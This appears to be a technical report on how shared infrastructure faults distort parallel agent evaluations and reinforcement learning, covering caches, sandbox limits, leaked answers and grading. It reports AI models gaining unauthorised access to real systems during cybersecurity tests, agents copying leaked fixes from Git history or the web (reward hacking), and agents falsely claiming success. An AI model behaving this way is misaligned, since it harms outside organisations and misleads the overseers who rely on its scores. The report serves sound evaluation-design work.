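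If this is right, the first of five agents to request a page would get the old version, and later ones would get the new version. If all five request it at the same moment, they might all get the old version. In either case, a developer cannot conclude from a request in the website's log that the agent used the current page.

The age of the data also depends on the company. For about three days, the researchers asked each service every 45 minutes for public values that only increase, such as the number of the latest block in a blockchain. Google's answers were typically almost current, OpenAI's were about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Agents that all use one service may therefore agree on a value that is many hours old. Answers from several companies' services could still be outdated, but they would probably differ, which would give the developer a reason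 to check.

### Frozen copies of websites

Researchers sometimes use old data on purpose. If a test of agents relies on live websites, a page may change or disappear between two runs, which makes the scores hard to compare. A snapshot, or saved copy of the pages, gives every agent the same material.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared live web access with snapshots on two sets of research tasks, using two models for each. Scores were 7 to 38 percentage points higher with the snapshot in all four comparisons. On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and advertisements filled much of the space available for tool results. The snapshots contained pages from the tasks' official reference sources, which the researchers had checked by hand. The higher scores may therefore come partly from better material, and the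 researchers caution against attributing the difference to changes in the web.

A snapshot also gives every attempt the same outdated data. If it lacks an important page, every repeat of the test lacks that page too. If a company has changed its chief executive since the snapshot, an agent may report the old name and pass because the answer key is equally old. A newer model that gives the current name could fail. Researchers can reduce these problems by stating the snapshot's date in the task and updating the pages and the answer key together, but each update makes new scores harder to compare with earlier ones. Researchers still need some live runs to learn how agents cope with missing or changing pages.

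### Remedies and their costs

The laptop example shows how the main remedies differ. The calls take place at the same times as before.

| Method | Calls to the shop | Agents that receive $950 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute expiry | 1 | 0 |
| Three-minute expiry | 3 | 3 |
| One-minute expiry for real-time data | 5 | 4 |
| Ten-minute expiry, with the retrieval time shown | 1 | 0, but each agent can see how old the price is |
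| Ten-minute expiry, with one uncached read at the end | 2 | 0, but the harness finds the difference |

Shortening the expiry time for every tool is simple, but it gives up the savings from caching data that rarely changes. Setting the expiry time by data type avoids much of that loss, since prices can expire after a minute while encyclopedia articles stay cached for an hour or more. The harness must then classify each request. Zhai and colleagues used a language model for this, and it was right nearly 90% of the time. If the model classifies a price request as static knowledge, every agent may get an hour-old price.

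Showing agents the retrieval time takes almost no effort, and Anthropic's service already supplies it to developers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether agents act on it. In experiments by Dip and colleagues, many agents that received a warning about a count reported the count anyway, so agents may not act on the retrieval time either. It may be more useful to the developer. If five attempts all used a price retrieved at 10:00:00, the developer can see that they relied on the same reading and do not independently confirm the price.

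An uncached read before the developer accepts the result requires one extra call for the whole group. If it returns $950 when the attempts relied on $900, the harness can discard the old entry. Any attempt that based later decisions on the old price then has to run again, which takes more work than the read. An uncached read does not help if the API itself computes the wrong value.

The read must bypass every cache, including the search service's. Chen and colleagues forced all three services to fetch a page again by adding a random item to its web address, and newer versions of Anthropic's tool have a setting that switches off the cache. Another option is to ask the website to send the page only if it has changed. This saved little in most cases when Mansoor and colleagues tried it on live websites, because only 11.3% of the servers confirmed that a page was unchanged.

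## Misconfigured sandboxes and exhausted resources

Agents with correct and current data can still fail because their sandboxes lack something they need. Developers usually list the operating system, packages and settings in a configuration file, build one container image from it and start every attempt from that image. Other settings limit how much memory a sandbox can use and which network addresses it can reach. A mistake in the file or the settings therefore affects every sandbox.

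Suppose five agents each have to repair a program that adds up a London shop's sales by month. The table shows what four mistakes in the set-up would do.

| Mistake | What the agents see | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing package: the image lacks the library that runs the tests | An error that names the library | The agents must install it before they can test their repairs |
| Wrong environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start): the time zone is Tokyo | Nothing unusual | Sales from the last evening of each month count towards the next month, and all five agents get the same wrong totals |
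| Blocked network route: the rules do not permit the address that supplies packages | A refusal or a timeout | No agent can install anything |
| Low memory limit | A program that stops abruptly, often without an explanation | Agents that load all the sales at once fail, while those that read them line by line finish |

Only the wrong time zone is a silent fault. The mistakes can also combine. A missing package is a minor problem if agents can download it, but if the network rules also block the download, all five agents have a persistent fault that none can repair.

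Obstacles like these are common in agent tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a library it could not import. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles caused fewer than 40% of the failures. The researchers also saw one change outside the sandbox stop several agents. When OpenAI removed a request parameter for its o3 and o4-mini models, harnesses that still sent it broke.

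### Memory limits in Terminal-Bench

Container software normally reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and shuts the container down if its memory use reaches a kill limit. If both are set to 4 GB, a program that needs 4.1 GB for one second ends the attempt. Raising the kill limit to 12 GB would let the attempt continue.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the effect of setting the two numbers equal. Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Their scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Their cluster killed any container that exceeded the recommended amount, whereas the leaderboard's sandbox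 provider allows brief overruns.

The engineers then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. They kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the range of chance |
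| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented errors in 3.7% of attempts, so preventing them could have raised the success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points. The actual difference was about two points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Anthropic's engineers attribute the small difference to most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit being ones the agent would have failed anyway, because it was not on the way to a correct solution, and they report seeing this in their data. The scores alone do not prove this, because they are also consistent with success in about half of the attempts where errors were prevented.

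Raising the memory limit beyond three times the recommended amount made the benchmark easier as well as more reliable. Removing the limit altogether lowered the error rate by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost four, so more than half of the gain in success must have come from attempts that would not have crashed. Agents could now install large packages, start demanding programs and run memory-intensive test suites.

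Anthropic therefore recommends that benchmarks specify both the guarantee and the kill limit for each task, with a gap wide enough to absorb brief spikes but too narrow to change the scores noticeably. For Terminal-Bench, a kill limit of three times the guarantee met both conditions. The engineers also advise scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the set-ups match. They found an effect in the same direction in other Claude models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

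The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. The engineers varied the memory on 227 of its problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline.

A high kill limit can let parallel attempts exhaust the memory of the machine they share. Ten containers guaranteed 4 GB each fit on a machine with 64 GB, but if six of them reach 12 GB at once, those six need 72 GB and the whole machine runs out of memory. Parallel attempts at one task are especially likely to peak together because they start together and often go through the same stages.

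### How many attempts a limit affects

An average error rate does not show how often parallel attempts crash together. If every attempt had the same independent 5.8% chance of an infrastructure error, all five attempts at a task would crash less than one time in a million. If instead 5.8% of the tasks exceeded their limit on every attempt, all five attempts would crash on 5.8% of the tasks. Anthropic does not report which case is closer to its results. A momentary spike may occur in one attempt and not in the next, while a library too large for the container will fail to install every time.

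In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic warns that attempts are not independent if they fail because of the same limitation, such as too little memory, so the results do not reliably measure the agent. Ten failures caused by one memory limit may provide no more information about the agent than one.

A fixed memory limit can stop some attempts at a task but not others. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing Python's usual data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, and their attempts stay within the limit. Under a generous limit, installing the libraries also works.

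The chance h that an attempt hits this fault therefore depends on the agent's first decision. Suppose one model installs the large libraries in 90% of its attempts and another does so in 20%. Five attempts by the first model would all run out of memory 59% of the time. If the second model made two of the five attempts, this would fall to about 3%. Mixing models helps here, unlike with the department filter in *SilentProbe*, because some models usually take an approach that works. Telling the agents about the memory limit might produce the same variety with a single model, but Anthropic did not test this.

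Differences in resource limits also complicate comparisons between models, because a tight limit favours agents that write lean code and a generous one favours agents that make good use of large libraries. A developer who chooses a model under one limit and uses it under another may have chosen the wrong model.

### Overload caused by the attempts themselves

Some faults occur only when several attempts run at once. For instance, sandboxes on one machine may have separate memory limits but write to the same disk. If 100 GB are free and 50 agents each try to download 3 GB of libraries, the disk has room for only 33 of the downloads. Once the disk is full, no agent on that machine can save a file, even one whose lean code keeps it within its own memory limit. A file that an agent is saving when the disk fills may also be truncated, so the next program that reads it gets incomplete data.

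Network ports can cause a similar conflict. A port is a number that directs incoming connections to a particular program on a machine, and normally only one program can listen on a given port. Containers usually have their own set of ports, but developers sometimes let them use the host's. Suppose five coding agents share a host's ports and each starts a test copy of a website on port 8080. The first succeeds, and the other four get a "port in use" error. An agent that overlooks the error and opens the website on port 8080 will see the first agent's version. It may then conclude that its own code works, or spend an hour looking for a bug that is in the first agent's code.

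Quotas are perhaps the easiest resource to exhaust. Suppose 50 agents share one access key for an API that accepts 300 requests a minute and refuses the rest until the next minute begins. If each agent sends a request every six seconds, the quota is enough for only 30 agents. With 50, they use it up after 36 seconds, and the API refuses every request for the remaining 24, including some from each agent.

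What happens next depends on the harness:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 agents | All finish after 6 minutes |
| 50 agents; after a refusal, the harness retries three times, one second apart, then gives up | All 50 stop within the first 45 seconds |
| 50 agents; after a refusal, the harness waits for the next minute | All finish after about 10 minutes |
| 50 agents; the harness limits each to six requests a minute | All finish after about 10 minutes, without any refusals |
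| 30 agents, followed by the other 20 | All finish after 12 minutes |

With the three quick retries, 30 agents all complete their attempts, but 50 agents complete none. The earlier formula for pass@k treated c, the probability of a shared fault, as fixed, so more attempts could never lower pass@k. Here c rises from zero with 30 agents to one with 50, so pass@k falls over that range. A developer who tests the harness with a single agent would not see the problem.

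Retries can also keep an overload going after its original cause is gone. Suppose the 50 agents instead query a database that answers ten requests a second in order of arrival. The agents together send about eight a second, so the database keeps up. Then it freezes for 30 seconds. Each agent waits five seconds for a reply, gives up and resends its request, so nearly 300 requests are waiting when the database recovers.

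The database needs almost 30 seconds to work through this queue, and by then the agents have timed out and resent their requests. Fifty agents that each resend every five seconds produce ten requests a second, exactly as many as the database can answer, so the queue never gets shorter. The database runs at full speed, but each reply arrives about 25 seconds after the agent stopped waiting for it.

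The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the harness doubles its waiting time after each failure. It should also add a random delay, because 50 copies of the same harness would otherwise retry at the same time. The overload ends sooner if the harness limits the number of retries or the database discards requests that nobody is waiting for.

It is unclear how often parallel agents overload their tools. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, with a harness that limited how many attempts ran at a time. They warn that rate-limit errors may have distorted their measurements of how long agents take, but do not report how many occurred. Anthropic lists network bandwidth and the number of simultaneous attempts among the factors that can affect a score. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because APIs respond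 more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure the effect. They suggest repeating a test at different times and on several days.

### Evaluations with unintended internet access

A sandbox can also give agents more access than the developer intended. An unintended network connection is a silent fault, because every program in the sandbox continues to work. In 2026, four AI developers disclosed incidents caused by such a connection. All four had used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates how well AI models can attack computer systems. In these evaluations, a model tries to break into a fictional company's systems inside a simulated network. The developers switch off some of the safeguards used in their released products, which makes isolating the network more important.

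The first of these disclosures was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Four of the runs were attempts at the same scenario and reached the same organisation. In every case, the prompt said the model had no internet access, although its machine was connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until the review.

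Other developers reported similar incidents over the following weeks. OpenAI (2026) attributed its own to a misconfigured environment at Irregular. Meta gave the same explanation for an incident with one of its models, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reported that Google had confirmed three incidents and that Irregular had traced them to the same security issues.

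| Developer | Date of disclosure in 2026 | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Six runs, three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website; OpenAI does not give the number of runs |
| Meta | August | One outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies, all in May |
| Anthropic | September | One more incident, from January |

Adding up these numbers would probably count some organisations twice. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several customers reached the same real website. Irregular had unknowingly given the fictional company in one scenario a name that matched a real internet domain, so some models mistook the real site for part of the exercise.

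Irregular traces the fault to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three in its July disclosure. The unintended connection was a factor in all three, while the matching name played a part in only one.

It is also unclear whether the connection was a technical error. Anthropic refers to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its supplier. An unnamed source told Sabin's outlet, Axios, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically have internet access. If so, each side may have relied on the other to know whether the network was closed, in which case checks by two organisations gave little more protection than checks by one.

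Using models from different companies offered no protection either, because the fault was in the environment they shared. When there were signs that a target was real, Anthropic's newest model recognised this and stopped its attack, but an older one continued. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The fault was hard to find because very few runs led to an incident. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer who read the records of 1,000 random runs would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. But the connection was also open in runs where the model stayed within the simulation, so a program that tried to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would have revealed the fault immediately. Anthropic lists checking all internet access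 paths before an evaluation among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Searching the records afterwards took far more work. Anthropic later found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the January incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same supplier.

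Evaluators sometimes provide internet access on purpose. According to OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute did so in evaluations that began on 25 July, so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The network worked as planned, but the prompt given to all the agents listed the simulated networks they were allowed to attack without explaining how they could use the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause.

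Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new containment process, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The cutoff covers all its customers, but it makes some tests less realistic. Irregular says certain scenarios need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet too.

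## Environment faults that let every attempt pass

A developer has a reason to investigate when all five attempts at a task fail, but usually accepts five passes, even if a fault in the environment produced them. Anthropic's guide to testing agents treats zero passes in 100 attempts as a likely sign of a broken task, but 100 passes caused by a fault look the same as 100 passes on an easy task. The guide suggests moving tests with high pass rates into a regression suite, which developers run continuously to confirm that an agent can still do what it could do before. A task that every attempt passes because of a fault would seem ideal for such a suite, but it would never detect a regression.

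As with matching answers, each further pass makes a shared fault more likely, even though the agreement between attempts looks like confirmation. Agents also pass easy tasks every time, so faulty tasks are hard to tell apart from easy ones.

An environment can produce false successes in at least three ways. A tool may confirm a change it did not make, the sandbox may contain the answer, or the starting state may already satisfy the goal. If developers train a model on such attempts, they also reward it for these false successes.

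### Changes that a tool confirms but never makes

A false write confirmation is a tool's reply that it has saved something when it has not. The agent gets the same message a working tool would send, so nothing prompts it to check.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, describe a clear case in MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated patient records:

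1. The agent sends a request to change a record.
2. The harness checks that the request is correctly formatted and replies that it "executed successfully".
3. The record stays as it was, because no code in the benchmark carries out the change.
4. The grader finds the success message in the transcript and compares the agent's request with the expected one.

Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks require such a change, but the grader never reads the changed record back. For 60 of these tasks, it uses only the transcript. For the other 90, it also checks stored records but still judges the change from the transcript.

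The benchmark's published success rates on these tasks, from 0 to 71.33% for 12 models, therefore measure whether agents wrote the right request. That is still a useful skill, and the benchmark's developers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that the harness sends the agent a false message that the request was carried out. An agent that checked the record would find no change and might send the request again, so the message could put careful agents at a disadvantage.

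Some tools make only part of the change they confirm. The car rental tool in AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, includes the end time in its success message but doesn't store it in the reservation. If five agents used the tool, all five would see the right end time in the confirmation, but none of their reservations would contain it. No AgentDojo task uses this tool, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least 5 of the benchmark's 25 data-changing tools differ from their descriptions. The real number may be higher, because their automated checker missed most of the defects they planted to test it.

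Repairing such a fault can lower scores. A tool in another benchmark, tau2-bench, adds data to a customer's mobile phone plan. Its description requires the line to be active, but the check for this was disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of actions in which the tool adds data to a suspended line. The grader passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them after the repair. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so the experiment does not show how often real agents benefit from it.

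Tools outside benchmarks can also drop a change silently. *Resilient Write* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent tried to save a technical report containing login headers with redacted keys. The agent received no signal that the write had been blocked.

Asking agents to verify their work helps only if the verification is genuine. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents create a report and an issue (a task-list entry) in GitLab, a platform for software projects, and then verify the result. In one condition, the verification tool returned a forged confirmation without checking anything. All 24 GPT-4o mini runs in this condition produced the right report and issue, but only one met all the requirements, which included a genuine verification. With working tools, 22 of 24 runs met them all. The harness kept its own record of which operations had run. When it used that record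 to decide whether the agent needed another turn, 23 of 24 runs with the forged confirmation met all the requirements.

### Answers left in the sandbox

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed. Their developers restore each program to its state before the fix and ask an agent to fix the bug. But Git, which most programmers use to track changes, keeps every saved version in a folder inside the project. If the container image includes the complete folder, every sandbox contains the fix, and an agent can display it with one command.

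*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the history of Django, a toolkit for building websites, and found the later commit that fixed its bug. It then made the same changes, including the explanatory comments. The repaired program works, and a human programmer might well have searched the history too. But a new bug has no later fix to find, so the pass is weak evidence that the agent can repair one.

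Removing only the later commits does not remove the answer if the bug was repaired before and came back, because the earlier repair is still in the history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched for the bug's issue number, found an earlier repair and followed it almost line by line. The benchmark's normal harness prevents this by deleting the whole history and starting a new one with a single commit.

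Traces of earlier attempts can have the same effect. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the Git history left by previous attempts. Leftover files can also make attempts fail, for example when earlier downloads fill a disk, but people are more likely to notice failures. If a second attempt copies the first, the two are no longer independent. The first may have done all the work, and any mistake the tests miss would appear in both.

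Two groups of researchers have measured how much leaked history raises scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran eight models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, before and after removing the later commits. An earlier clean-up had covered only Python projects. After the full clean-up, scores fell by 8.0 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 5.0 for Kimi 2.6 and 2.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash, and no model scored higher. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's cloud division, found that leaked history raised scores on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, by up to 6.9 points.

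### Cursor's test

Agents with internet access can also look for the repair online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested the combined effect of both routes. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

Cursor first had an auditing agent read the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without showing it which attempts had passed. According to the auditor, Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and searched the Git history for it in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Jain does not report how often the auditor's verdicts were right.

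In one attempt on SWE-bench Multilingual, the container image contained a hint. The task concerned a 2019 bug in a program called jq, and the agent tried to reproduce it with the sandbox's copy. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

Cursor then reran the benchmarks with a stricter harness that replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages.

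| Benchmark and model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The last two rows show that leaks can change a ranking. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 Max by almost three points with the standard harness and lost to it by more than four with the strict one.

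Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because its Composer 2.5 model competes with Anthropic's models. However, Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor does not consider Composer's standard score there reliable. The argument also benefits CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, which uses non-public code. The two studies of leaked history support Cursor's result about Git, but they did not test internet access.

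The strict harness may also have removed legitimate help, such as the online documentation programmers use and the further details linked in some bug reports. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this drawback of its own ban on web access but considers the risk of leaks more serious. Cursor changed the history and the internet access together, so its scores do not show how much of the drop came from each change, or from lost documentation.

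The size of the drop may also differ in other setups. Cursor's images dated from before SWE-bench's developers removed later commits, and agents searched for existing fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

### How much a leak inflates a score

Let s be the share of tasks with a leaked answer, and p the agent's success rate without leaks. If the agent uses every leak and passes every leaked task, then

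measured rate = s + (1 − s) × p

The first term counts the leaked tasks, all of which the agent passes. The second counts the other tasks, which it passes at its usual rate. Solving for s and inserting Cursor's scores for Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro gives

s = (0.871 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730) ≈ 0.52

Leaks in about half of the tasks would thus explain the difference. Besides the two assumptions above, this estimate assumes that the strict harness blocks every leak and removes no legitimate help, and that the leaked tasks are as hard as the others. If Opus could instead have solved none of the leaked tasks by itself, leaks in only 14% of the tasks would produce the same drop.

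Cursor's audit supports the higher figure. If 87.1% of attempts passed and 63% of those had retrieved the repair, about 55% of all attempts retrieved the repair and passed. The 87.1% and 63% figures come from the same company and standard runs, but the auditor did not use the scores.

Retrieving half of the answers raised the score by only 14 points because Opus would have solved most of those tasks anyway. The inflation is s × (1 − p), where s is the share of answers retrieved and p is the success rate without leaks, so the same leak helps a weak agent more than a strong one. With s = 0.52, an agent with a true success rate of 73% would score 87% and one with a rate of 54% would score 78%, shrinking the difference between them from 19 points to nine.

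If agents search for the answer only occasionally, running several attempts makes it more likely that at least one passes by copying it. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task by itself, but the repair is in the Git history. If each attempt has an independent 9% chance of copying the repair, a single attempt passes 9% of the time, but at least one of five passes 38% of the time. A developer who keeps any passing attempt would then select one that copied the repair.

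### Tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing

Sometimes an agent passes without doing anything because the starting state already meets the goal. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Its grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, and in some tasks also checks the agent's replies for required text.

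In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task has no required text, so an agent that never looks at the ticket also passes.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, tested an agent that ends every conversation immediately without doing any work. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the shop tasks. It passes the same tasks every time, so all of its attempts at those tasks agree, and more attempts would not change these figures.

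Several real models scored below the idle agent's 38%. When Kapoor and colleagues ran models on 50 of the airline tasks, GPT-5 passed 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%. A model can score below 38% by making wrong changes in tasks that require none. It may still pass some tasks that do require a change, which the idle agent always fails, so a lower total alone does not show that the model is less capable than the idle agent.

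This flaw can also turn an obvious fault into false passes. When the airline's API is down, no attempt can change the database. If the harness still grades the attempts, they all pass the same 38% of tasks, and the developer may mistake a complete outage for a weak model's score.

Developers can easily find such tasks before a test begins by running an agent that does nothing. They can then require evidence of the intended work, such as a lookup of the ticket and a refusal that gives the right reason. Requiring certain words in the reply is not enough. The checklist's researchers also tried an agent that outputs all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

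### Checking the result by another route

When a tool falsely confirms a write, it misleads anyone who judges the attempt by its transcript. Agents also claim success falsely when no tool has misled them. Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 attempts on tau2-bench and found false claims of this kind in 45 to 48% of the failed airline and shop attempts. Language models acting as judges often missed them because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. A more careful judge would catch some of these claims, but would not catch a claim based on a tool's false confirmation.

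The remedy is to read the stored result through a route that the agent's tools do not use. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains a harness that does this. In its example, a customer wants to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. The agent says that it has added the request, but the booking is unchanged. ThinkingBox checks such a task as follows:

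1. For each attempt, it starts new copies of the tool servers and loads the same initial records. The booking contains no requests, and the customer's support ticket is open.
2. The agent uses the permitted tools to work on the task.
3. When the conversation ends, the harness retrieves the resulting records through a reserved call that the agent never sees.
4. A program checks whether the booking contains the request and the ticket is closed with the right explanation.
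5. The harness shuts down the servers, so the next attempt cannot find anything left behind.

An agent that does nothing fails this task because the starting records do not meet the goal. A language model judges only what the records cannot show, such as whether the agent told the customer that a quiet room depends on availability.

Reading the stored result does not catch every spurious success:

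| Fault | Does a check of the stored result catch it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| False write confirmation | Yes, the change is missing | Repairing the tool |
| Leaked answer | No, the copied repair is correct | Removing the history, restricting the internet, reading transcripts of passing attempts |
| Goal already met | No, the final state is correct | Running an agent that does nothing, requiring evidence of the work |

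The second route also has to be independent of the first. In ThinkingBox, the reserved call goes to the same server that carried out the agent's requests, so a bug in how that server stores or reads records could affect both. A direct query to a separate database would avoid this. Gupta's GitLab study had a similar limit. Two separately written grading programs agreed on all 1,879 outcomes in the main experiment, but both read the same saved observations, so neither could detect an error in collecting them.

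A check can also give the wrong result because of when it runs. *Incident-Arena* (2026) ran 17 attempts at repairing a database while an outside process broke it again about once a second. In 11 of them, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after a test write succeeded just before the next break. The benchmark's own checks of the database failed all 11. A check that runs too early or reads an outdated copy can miss a successful change, so a harness that finds no change should wait and read again before it rejects the attempt.

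## Shared faults in reinforcement learning

Developers also use parallel attempts to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. A fault in the execution layer can therefore have effects long after someone has repaired it, because the model may have learned from wrong scores.

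### How a group of attempts trains an agent

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each round has four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, for example eight.
2. A program such as a test suite gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The trainer, the program that updates the model, compares each reward with those of the whole group.
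4. The trainer makes the model's choices in the better attempts more likely and its choices in the worse ones less likely.

The result of the comparison in step 3 is called the advantage. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, write it as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not that step contributed to the result.

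*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the advantage formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of n attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(n − k)). When half of the attempts pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. Otherwise, the rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in size. For example, if one of eight attempts passes, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

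### What a fault does to a group of eight

Suppose an API is down and all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula gives 0/0, which trainers avoid by adding a tiny number to σ.) A task that is too hard for the agent has the same effect. According to *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), some training methods discard such groups, and others change how they distribute attempts among tasks. Extra attempts may eventually produce a pass on a hard task, but not on one with a persistent fault.

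Now suppose the agent normally passes half the time, and the eight attempts run on two hosts, four on each. One host is broken, so its four attempts fail. Two of the four attempts on the other host pass. The group then has two passes instead of four:

| Attempts | Advantage if both hosts work | Advantage if one host is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes on the working host | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two failures on the working host | −1 | −0.58 |
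| Two on the broken host that would have passed | +1 | −0.58 |
| Two on the broken host that would have failed | −1 | −0.58 |

Two attempts that would have earned +1 now get −0.58, so the trainer discourages whatever the agent did in them, including correct work. It also discourages the real failures less than it should.

A fault can also pass attempts that should fail. Suppose the agent cannot solve the task, but a faulty test program passes two of its eight attempts. Those two get +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in those two. If the fault occurs at random, the behaviour it rewards varies between groups and the effects partly cancel out, but they add up if the fault favours a particular behaviour, such as searching for a leaked answer.

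If the fault makes all eight attempts pass, the advantages are zero again. *LEGO-RL* (2026) gives an example from the training of coding agents, where the grader itself applied the reference repair in 2.5% of cases, so the reward in those cases did not depend on the agent's work.

A fault that affects every attempt in a group equally wastes those attempts, but the model can learn something false from a fault that affects only some of them. With retries, by contrast, a fault does less damage if it misses some attempts.

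### Shared faults and separate faults in training

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) compared the two situations by training a small model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. Each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a brief error, a rate limit, outdated data or a shortened list. In one version, all eight attempts at a task met the same faults if they made the same calls, while in the other, each attempt had its own faults.

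The model learned nothing from groups with identical rewards, which made up 52 to 54% of groups with shared faults and about 13% with separate faults. Yet the agents trained with shared faults did slightly better in the final test, completing 66.8% of tasks under faults, compared with 61.8% for those trained with separate faults. One possible reason is that shared faults reduce the effect of luck when attempts are compared. At the start of training, the faults an attempt met explained about a third of the variation in rewards.

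The evidence for this benefit is weak. The final result was better with shared faults in all three pairs of training runs, but average success during training was better in only two, which missed the criterion Sakib had set in advance. Agents could recover from most of the simulated faults. Only about a tenth were outages that lasted for the rest of the attempt, so the result provides little evidence about an API that stays down.

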